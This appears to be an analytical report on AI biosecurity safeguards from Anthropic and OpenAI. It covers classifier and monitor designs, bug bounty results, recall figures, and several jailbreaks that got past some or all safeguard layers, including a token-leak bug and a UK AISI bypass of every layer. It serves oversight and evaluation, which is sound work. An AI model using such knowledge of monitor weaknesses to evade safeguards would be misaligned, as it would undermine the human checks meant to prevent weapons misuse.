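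| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system adds about 1% to computation for Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the system in the 2025 paper.

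Anthropic reports that its new system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about one request in 2,000, down 87% from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with Anthropic's own later version of the two-classifier design, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The final design is probably more robust than the first, but finding only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of that. If the two designs were equally easy to break, that many attempts would find three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, although one red-teamer can make thousands of related attempts. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs. The three newer designs together had eight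 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original's rate, which is better evidence that the redesign as a whole helped.

No bounty participant found an attack that got all eight questions answered against either of the last two designs. Four such attacks had worked on the original design and one on the exchange classifier. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the design with two external classifiers, which bounty participants had missed in 569,000 attempts.

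### Testing between releases

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had altered the classifiers repeatedly since May 2025, both to make them more robust and to reduce costs. Before a significant change goes live, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new system. (The wider biology classifiers for Fable 5 came later, in June 2026.)

This rule covers changes to the classifiers, so a new model behind unchanged classifiers does not automatically get a new bounty. Instead, under the May 2025 safeguards report, a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the state of the safeguards before a novel model is released. This may be enough, since Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier work found the system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers and much less on the model behind them. That reasoning is fair for external classifiers but weaker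 when part of the classifier is a probe of the model itself.

Anthropic also runs a standing bounty through HackerOne, which has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a guarded model, which they may attack using only eight set questions about biology. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000, and partial ones earn less. In May 2025 the top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic worked out as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. The company can train its classifiers on the attempts, including failed ones.

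Government testers get more help than bounty participants. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave red-teamers from the American and British AI institutes direct access to classifier scores. The red-teamers can use the scores to refine an attack between attempts, so they test the classifiers harder than attackers who see only whether the model answered.

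Safeguards can fail even when the classifier is accurate. During the first large red-teaming exercise, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this bug. Anthropic now regularly sends identical test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checks that all three block the same content. These tests cannot help with traffic that bypasses the classifiers, like the contractor chats that The Next Web reported.

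By February 2026, Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" its offline monitoring for jailbreaks because it had not found the monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize".

That may be a reasonable use of staff time, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence about real use. Bounties bring in jailbreaks from people who want to report them, and the vendors Anthropic pays to search public forums and black markets can find jailbreaks that people share or sell. Neither method would detect someone who finds a jailbreak alone and uses it quietly, and offline monitoring was the layer best suited to detecting such a person.

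### One day in five to ten

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if anyone could readily find it with an internet search. Nine months later, the company was not aware of any since the launch. Its vendors had found none in private forums either, although Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right forums.

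The jailbreaks that reached Anthropic privately, through the bounty and outside red-teamers, took longer to fix than it had hoped. In 2025 it had expected to fix many weaknesses in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, and to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental flaw. Training was unlikely to be the bottleneck, since making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes in one experiment. That classifier, retrained on variants of earlier attacks, cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Evaluation took another hour or two, and deployment could add days. By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of these jailbreaks, but it gave no figures for how long the fixes took.

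Slow repairs matter for the prediction because the share of time that public jailbreaks are available is roughly the time each one takes to fix divided by the time between them. If repairs took ten days, Anthropic could keep that share within 10% with a new public jailbreak every 100 days. If repairs took 60 days, a single public jailbreak a year would bring the share to 16%, close to the upper end of the prediction. Anthropic did better than it predicted because no jailbreak became public, so its repair speed was never tested against one. The bounty may have helped, since it pays the people most likely to find a jailbreak and binds them to secrecy.

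Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a working jailbreak degrades the model's answers. On a set of PhD-level science questions, Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that degrade the answers even less.

### When software beats the bounty hunters

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters. The comparison covered bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and used eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while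 the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Anthropic announced the wins without the underlying scores, so readers cannot tell from them how much dangerous information the automated system obtained. Beating the best human answer to each question is also different from finding one universal jailbreak that works on all eight. An outside attacker would have to build a comparable system and run it without getting banned. Still, Anthropic judged the automated findings more substantial overall than those of its bounties, and the experts who had used automated tools against the earlier design had also found what the bounty missed.

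The result weakens the evidence that later models inherited from human bounties. A finding such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" applies only to the people who took part and the tools they had. It sets a lower bound on the classifiers' vulnerability, and the automated comparison suggests that they are more vulnerable than that. The calculations behind the bounty are also out of date, since 50 hours of skilled labour is a much weaker barrier if software can do the work in two days. Results from a 2025 bounty are still useful for comparing classifiers tested under the same conditions, but they are weak evidence of how long any of them would resist a well-equipped attacker in late 2026.

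The same tool could reduce Anthropic's need to rely on evidence from earlier releases. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran three generations of classifiers and released Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, among other models. A bounty lasting months is too slow for that schedule, but Anthropic could run a two-day test on every combination of model and classifier before release. It would then not have to decide in advance which changes are significant enough to test. Anthropic would still need human red-teamers, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their defences to a limited set of cases, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

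Better attacks also make it harder to check Anthropic's promise to keep its safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to run the new automated attacks on the old classifiers. The current classifiers could easily pass that comparison and still be easier to break with the tools of late 2026 than the originals were with the tools of 2025. The roadmap allows for this, since Anthropic commits to maintaining the rigour of its protections but says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

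## Why did Claude Fable 5 need more than the inherited protections?

Until May 2026, Anthropic used its biological classifiers mainly to stop people with basic technical training from making known weapons. On 9 June 2026, it released a model that it thought could also speed up expert teams trying to develop new ones. Much of what such a team would ask looks like ordinary advanced biology, which the existing classifiers let through. Anthropic kept those classifiers and added a second, far broader set.

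### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights but differ in which classifiers run. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with the new classifiers on, and offered Mythos 5, with some of them off, to vetted partners. The first partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, and were exempt only from the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that it also planned to give a small number of biologists the model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off but the cybersecurity ones still on.

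In April, Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview, a similar model, to the public because its safeguards were not yet strong enough. Anthropic split the next model in two, which let it sell Fable 5 widely before the new classifiers were precise. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

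### A wider net

Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

Such attackers can disguise their work as legitimate research, some of which also involves pathogens and toxins. Developers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier trained to detect weapons work has little basis for judging a request that a vaccine laboratory might also send. Anthropic therefore decided to restrict the whole field of research, with exceptions for people it had checked.

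| | Inherited ASL-3 classifiers | New biology and chemistry classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers them | A narrow range of weapons-related requests | At launch, most biology and chemistry; since August 2026, mainly dual-use research |
| Main concern | People with basic training making known weapons | Well-resourced teams developing new weapons |
| What happens next | Anthropic blocks the answer | A less capable Claude model answers, or Anthropic blocks the request |
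| Where else they run | All recent frontier Claude models | Later Fable models and Opus 5.5 |

Fable 5 also came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model, and work on building frontier AI models.

In the Claude apps, a request that triggers one of the new classifiers goes automatically to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app tells the user which model answered. Anthropic calls this fallback. The API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, has no fallback by default. Anthropic blocks the flagged request and returns a categorized reason. Developers can write code that tries another model or opt in to having Anthropic pass the request to one automatically.

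Fallback makes a broad classifier easier to tolerate, because users flagged by mistake still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. It also doesn't bypass the older protections, since Anthropic guarded Opus 4.8 with ASL-3 classifiers too. But fallback protects against the new danger only while the replacement model is clearly worse at the dangerous work.

Anthropic reported much more testing of the new cybersecurity classifiers than of the new biology ones. Its launch announcement describes a bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards produced no universal jailbreak. It gives no comparable result for biology.

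### What the tests found

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from an exercise in plant protection. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan, from start to finish, how to make crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists.

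Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders assumed teams of the same size, Mythos 5 made the work about 20 to 48 times faster.

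The exercise could not establish Anthropic's conclusion that access to the model had "nullified" the specialists' advantage, because every team had the model and nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. There were also only six teams, so generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if background made no difference. The result is still decent evidence that the specialists had no large advantage while everyone was using Mythos 5. The figure for time saved is rougher, because the graders estimated it and nobody did the work without AI.

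The capsid test was about adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. A capsid is a virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 altered capsid sequences, and the models had to estimate how likely each was to assemble correctly. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

Each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one, it could use only its own reasoning. In another, it could use ESM-2, an AI model built for proteins. In the other three, it could train its own protein model on different sets of public data. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five conditions.

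The launch announcement stressed that Mythos-class models had beaten dedicated protein models by reasoning alone. But according to the system card, every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten ESM-2, so this result cannot explain why Fable 5 needed more protection than Opus 4.8. When Anthropic supplied data on a different type of the virus, Mythos Preview and the weaker models did worse than they had without it, as if it had misled them. Mythos 5 did not do worse, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

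Even so, the capsid test seems to have had little influence on which models got the new classifiers, since Opus 5 did at least as well on it but did not get them.

Expert red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with a small control group of three who had only the internet, and found that the model helped significantly. The biology exercises had no control group. In a separate trial, five teams of three developed catastrophic biological scenarios with the model. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps.

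### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be close to CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but still below it for two main reasons. The model was good at recombining and extending published work but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. Its strategic judgment was also poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway, and it failed to account for how errors would build up over a long project. Reviewers repeatedly had to get it to revise or withdraw optimistic plans.

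The first weakness looks less certain given Anthropic's launch announcement, published the same day, in which the company called Mythos 5 its first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

The two accounts can both be right. Being more inventive than Opus is a lower standard than replacing a world-leading specialist, and proposing one good hypothesis is easier than planning a whole research programme. The red-teamers also used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. But limited originality was one of the two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2, and Anthropic was already advertising progress in originality.

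Anthropic had other reasons for caution about its results. It could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It also expected the model to do worse in real research than in short, well-defined tests, especially when users lacked scientific expertise or skill with language models.

Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. The new classifiers reduced that risk only for people using Fable 5 through Anthropic's products, because anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without them. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards. It did not believe such states were prioritising this. States with weapons programmes are among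 the attackers Anthropic cited to justify the new classifiers, but they are also the best able to avoid them.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic had reworded CB-2 in this way twelve days before releasing Fable 5. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the April wording also required weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

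Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if its help would let a well-resourced team get from design to deployment when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic listed the updated threshold among its policy changes in its August 2026 risk report.

The new definition includes the rationale that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. A threshold is most useful if it marks the point at which the main barrier falls. The old April threshold might soon have covered every leading model without separating the more dangerous ones from the rest, because almost any model good enough for a biology laboratory will significantly help some expert team.

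The new wording no longer requires a weapon far worse than COVID-19, which makes that part easier to meet. This change made no difference to Mythos 5, because Anthropic kept it below the threshold based on the kind of help it gave, and the new wording is stricter about that.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that a model substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that scenario. Anthropic's findings support the worry. Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, and Anthropic thought it could "materially increase" an expert team's chances of success with a novel weapon, yet the model stayed below CB-2.

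The case for the new wording is that a developer can respond to such a model anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Mowshowitz expects the leading companies in general to do the same, treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold when it is obviously risky in the way the threshold was meant to measure. Mowshowitz also expects them to change the threshold, or find some way to ignore it, when a model that seems harmless crosses it.

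Anthropic protected the public in this case by adding the new classifiers voluntarily, but it set no rule requiring them on later models. It could narrow the classifiers two months later without changing its policy, and it had to decide separately whether each later model should have them.

### The cost, and the August correction

Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers every topic, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers affected people who asked about biology. The company later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. People trying to understand their symptoms or lab results could be diverted to Opus.

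On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks across its products dropped by about 85%.

Patients, students and healthcare professionals got most of the benefit. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

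The update cut the number of biology requests diverted to Opus by 85%, which suggests how imprecise the launch classifier was. Of every 100 biology requests it diverted, about 15 would still have gone to Opus after the update. If the updated classifier caught everything it was supposed to catch, Anthropic had diverted at least 85 of the original 100 unnecessarily.

The figure cannot show whether the new classifier caught everything it should, because a classifier that had become less sensitive would also trigger less often. Anthropic verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate for either version.

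Anthropic also did not mention a bug bounty for this update, although it had said in February that it generally runs one before significantly changing its classifiers. The update may have been safe, and the older ASL-3 classifiers still covered requests related to known weapons. But Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much protection remained after the update, though it did publish one for the gain in convenience.

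Meanwhile, the fallback model had improved. By August, diverted requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 rivalled Fable 5 on several automated biology tests. If Opus keeps improving, falling back to it will provide less protection unless Anthropic also restricts Opus or sends biology requests to an older model. In September, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1, so a biology request that fell back from Fable to Opus 5.5 would presumably trigger those safeguards again.

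### Fable 5.1 and the repeated exercise

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 after a new round of capability tests. The tests showed modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic again classified the model as below CB-2 and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. However, the new system card has little evidence that the biology classifiers worked on the new model. It has sections on the coverage and robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards, but no such sections for biology.

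For this release, Anthropic repeated the plant-protection exercise with slightly fewer teams.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist teams | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist teams | 3 | 3 |
| Time allowed | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Which group did better | Generalists: two of their teams beat every specialist team | Specialists, marginally |
| Best generalist team | Ahead of all specialist teams | Ahead of one specialist team on every measure, with the top score for innovation |
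| Further findings | Graders estimated 40 to 95 working days without AI | Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart; seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model |

With so few teams, the change in the order means very little. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, believes that generalists using the model close most of the gap with specialists, who keep a small advantage. Both results fit that view. For example, the specialists noticed that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways and involved a trade-off, which the model had not flagged. A team planning something dangerous might need that kind of knowledge to avoid failure.

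The red-teaming results were less consistent. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. No Claude model has yet received a 4. The biologists' median was 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower, even though the new model did slightly better overall in automated tests. Two of the three chemists rated it as highly as Mythos 5, and the third gave it 0.

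One likely reason for the low ratings is that the red-teamers used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which made it modestly less confident in its assessment. But it found similar weaknesses in the final model, including made-up estimates stated without hedging and laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Experts were more likely to catch such errors, which is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace them.

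*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion about CB-2. But the reviewers objected that the decision depended so heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They also pointed out that Anthropic let outsiders test a near-final version for other dangers, such as autonomous behavior, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. This criticism matters more as a model nears the threshold, because a single expert who is more sceptical or more impressed can then change the overall assessment.

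The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, underestimated Mythos 5.1. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The model still performed at the level of the best people in the field. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic should treat that result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

The August update had largely left out professional biologists, but by now they could apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives vetted users access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This differs somewhat from Anthropic's June plan to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5.1 was available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes.

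### Fable 5.2 changes the yardstick

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again found that the model did not reach CB-2. The system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports exercises on different subjects, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

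Graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 averaged 72.5 days, but that was for a different task, so these figures can't show whether Mythos 5.2 helped more or less than Mythos 5.

The feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, because a team can produce an unworkable plan quickly and still need a specialist to make it work. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of phage experts produced the best report overall. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially related to the problem.

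Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz was also unconvinced that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. The question about numbers is fair, because Anthropic has described the same kinds of weakness in each Mythos model since June without saying how much a model would have to improve on them to reach the threshold. Fixed pass marks can be crude, but without any, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is applying the same standard each time.

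Anthropic again released the model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program. As more organisations join, more of the protection depends on how well Anthropic checks who they are and what they do with the model.

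## How did OpenAI extend its High-capability safeguards from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI has kept the design it launched with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and replaced or strengthened its parts one at a time. The design combines refusal training for the model, a separate two-stage monitor, and account enforcement against users who keep asking for dangerous help. When OpenAI applied this system to GPT-5 three weeks later, it tested the new model's own behavior but reused the monitor's earlier results. Sixteen months on, OpenAI still rates its newest models High for biology and has rated none Critical, the next level up.

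### How much the two-stage monitor catches

The monitor sorts biological content into three groups. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not let anyone start laboratory work.

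The fast first stage only identifies text about biology. A reasoning model then classifies the response and determines whether the user may see it. For ChatGPT agent, the two stages checked the user's messages, the results from outside tools and the final answer.

Recall is the share of the things a detector should catch that it does catch. OpenAI measured a recall of 96.0% for the first stage and 83.8% for the second. Multiplying them gives the share that gets caught by both:

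0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804

The monitor would therefore stop about 80% of harmful content, assuming that the first stage recognises harmful biology as often as biology in general and that the second stage does equally well on the content the first passes to it. If both figures held for the same content, the combined recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8%, however much the two stages' errors overlapped.

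More importantly, the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI measured the first stage on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. For the second stage, it built a deliberately hard set that included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. The 80% figure is therefore probably too low for plainly dangerous requests and may be too high for an attacker who has had time to study the monitor.

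The model's refusal training also reduces the number of dangerous answers the monitor has to catch. In ChatGPT agent, that training failed on 12.1% of the hardest prompts from expert red-teamers. If the monitor missed a fifth of those failures, about 2.4% of such prompts would get a dangerous answer through to the user. This estimate is rough, because prompts that get past the model may also be more likely than average to get past the monitor. But it shows why OpenAI also needed account bans. Someone who sent 100 of these prompts could expect two or three useful answers, but would also leave about ten blocked answers on the account's record.

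Outside testers found the system decent but imperfect. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI fixed the weakness behind each one or decided that its policy allowed the content. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of its layers of safeguards, but none past all of them. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible steps before the monitor blocked the final answer.

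### GPT-5 takes over the system

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated its reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, as High capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model was only on the cusp of that level, and OpenAI classified it this way mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable.

OpenAI carried the High classification over to GPT-5 Thinking, although tests showed no clear gain in biological ability over o3, an older model it had not rated High. SecureBio found the two models about equally capable. GPT-5 Thinking scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 scored 42.0%. On a test of handling human pathogens, they scored 53.7% and 58.3%, respectively. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, in which models look for mistakes in 52 laboratory protocols that scientists wrote from their own experience and never published. GPT-5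 Thinking beat o3 on it by one percentage point.

GPT-5 also used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI reprinted the July test figures instead of running new tests. This was a reasonable shortcut because the monitor had not changed. Its weakness is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to answer risky questions differently, so the monitor was now reading different text.

OpenAI calls the new method safe-completions. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. That approach works badly when a user hides the purpose of a request, or when a question is safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. Safe-completions training rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within the safety policy. OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. When asked about a sensitive technique, the model may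 explain the principle and leave out working instructions.

OpenAI reran the two refusal tests it had used for ChatGPT agent:

| Model | Safe answers to red-teamers' hardest prompts | Safe answers to risky prompts resembling real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 93.6% | 96.8% |

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, and GPT-5 was clearly better. Compared with ChatGPT agent, whose safeguards it inherited, GPT-5 Thinking did better on the hardest prompts and slightly worse on the more realistic ones.

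GPT-5 was also the first model OpenAI treated as High that developers could build into their own software through its API. A developer may have thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot see, and one of them may be asking for dangerous help without the developer knowing. OpenAI therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user's requests. If an app repeatedly sent requests for harmful biology, OpenAI would recommend the identifier and could cut off a developer who declined to use it. The identifier lets OpenAI hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it, or ban one user without blocking the rest of the app. OpenAI also screens the traffic of customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

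OpenAI had less justification for applying one piece of its evidence to GPT-5. It argued that users were unlikely to combine harmless-looking parts into something dangerous, and cited its novice trial, which had tested only ChatGPT agent.

### What attackers found in GPT-5

OpenAI commissioned new attacks on GPT-5, which indirectly tested the inherited monitor. In blind comparisons, red-teamers trying to produce harmful biological conversations judged GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 60% of the time. This advantage was modest, but the 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67% excluded an even split.

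Nineteen biology PhDs then attacked the API for ten days. In about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered the information from three of those practically useful for weapons development, but found that the monitor would have blocked all three.

A much larger campaign ran on a public platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six families and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers wrongly graded as successes.

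The monitor caught all 58 harmful answers from the Gray Swan participants, which looks much better than its 83.8% recall on OpenAI's own test set. If the 58 examples had been independent, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. But they came from only six kinds of attack, so the true miss rate could be higher. The results also differed because OpenAI had filled its test set with cases that are hard for monitors, while the Gray Swan participants were mostly graded on what they could get the model to write.

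More skilled attackers got further. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and found one possible route past the monitoring, though using it badly degraded the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor's design and reasoning, found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals without making it less competent. One of them bypassed every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. OpenAI argued that an outsider developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

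That defence is stronger for one person using one account than for a patient attacker with several accounts. Even so, because the campaigns involved the new model's answers, they gave OpenAI better evidence about the monitor than the reprinted July figures did.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI kept the High classification for the main models that followed, including the Codex models for programming. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach to safety mitigations as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Referring back to earlier safeguards identifies them but does not show that they work equally well on the new model.

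GPT-5 Thinking Pro is the same model as GPT-5 Thinking, run with more computing power so it can follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI sensibly applied the standard version's safety results to it but measured its biological abilities separately, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near the threshold. The company was less strict with later Pro versions. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI applied GPT-5.5's results to GPT-5.5 Pro.

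Using the standard model's results for the Pro version matters little for the High threshold, because a Pro version of a High model is also High. It matters more for the Critical threshold. If the standard model is just below Critical, the extra computation might put the Pro version above it, and the standard model's results would not show this.

OpenAI also ran a separate biology bug bounty for GPT-5.5. The bigger technical change came with GPT-5.6, which had versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new kind of classifier, first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, that reads the model's internal activations as the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the answer is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

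The pause helps with a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT agent, where users could briefly see prohibited text before the monitor acted. OpenAI uses the pause only in higher-risk cases. It has to retrain the classifier for each model, as Anthropic does with its probes.

The refusals built into GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly weaker than GPT-5.5's. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biological requests, down from 95.8%, and to 91.1% of dual-use ones, down from 92.6%. But it wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless biology questions, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. This trade-off was good for most users, but it also made the protection depend more on the monitor.

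### Stronger refusals in GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, reversed this tradeoff. OpenAI trained it against attacks written by other AI models, and trained its refusals separately from the monitor to make the two less likely to fail on the same requests. The table compares the models without the monitor.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
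| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe biology requests answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use requests answered safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks resisted | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

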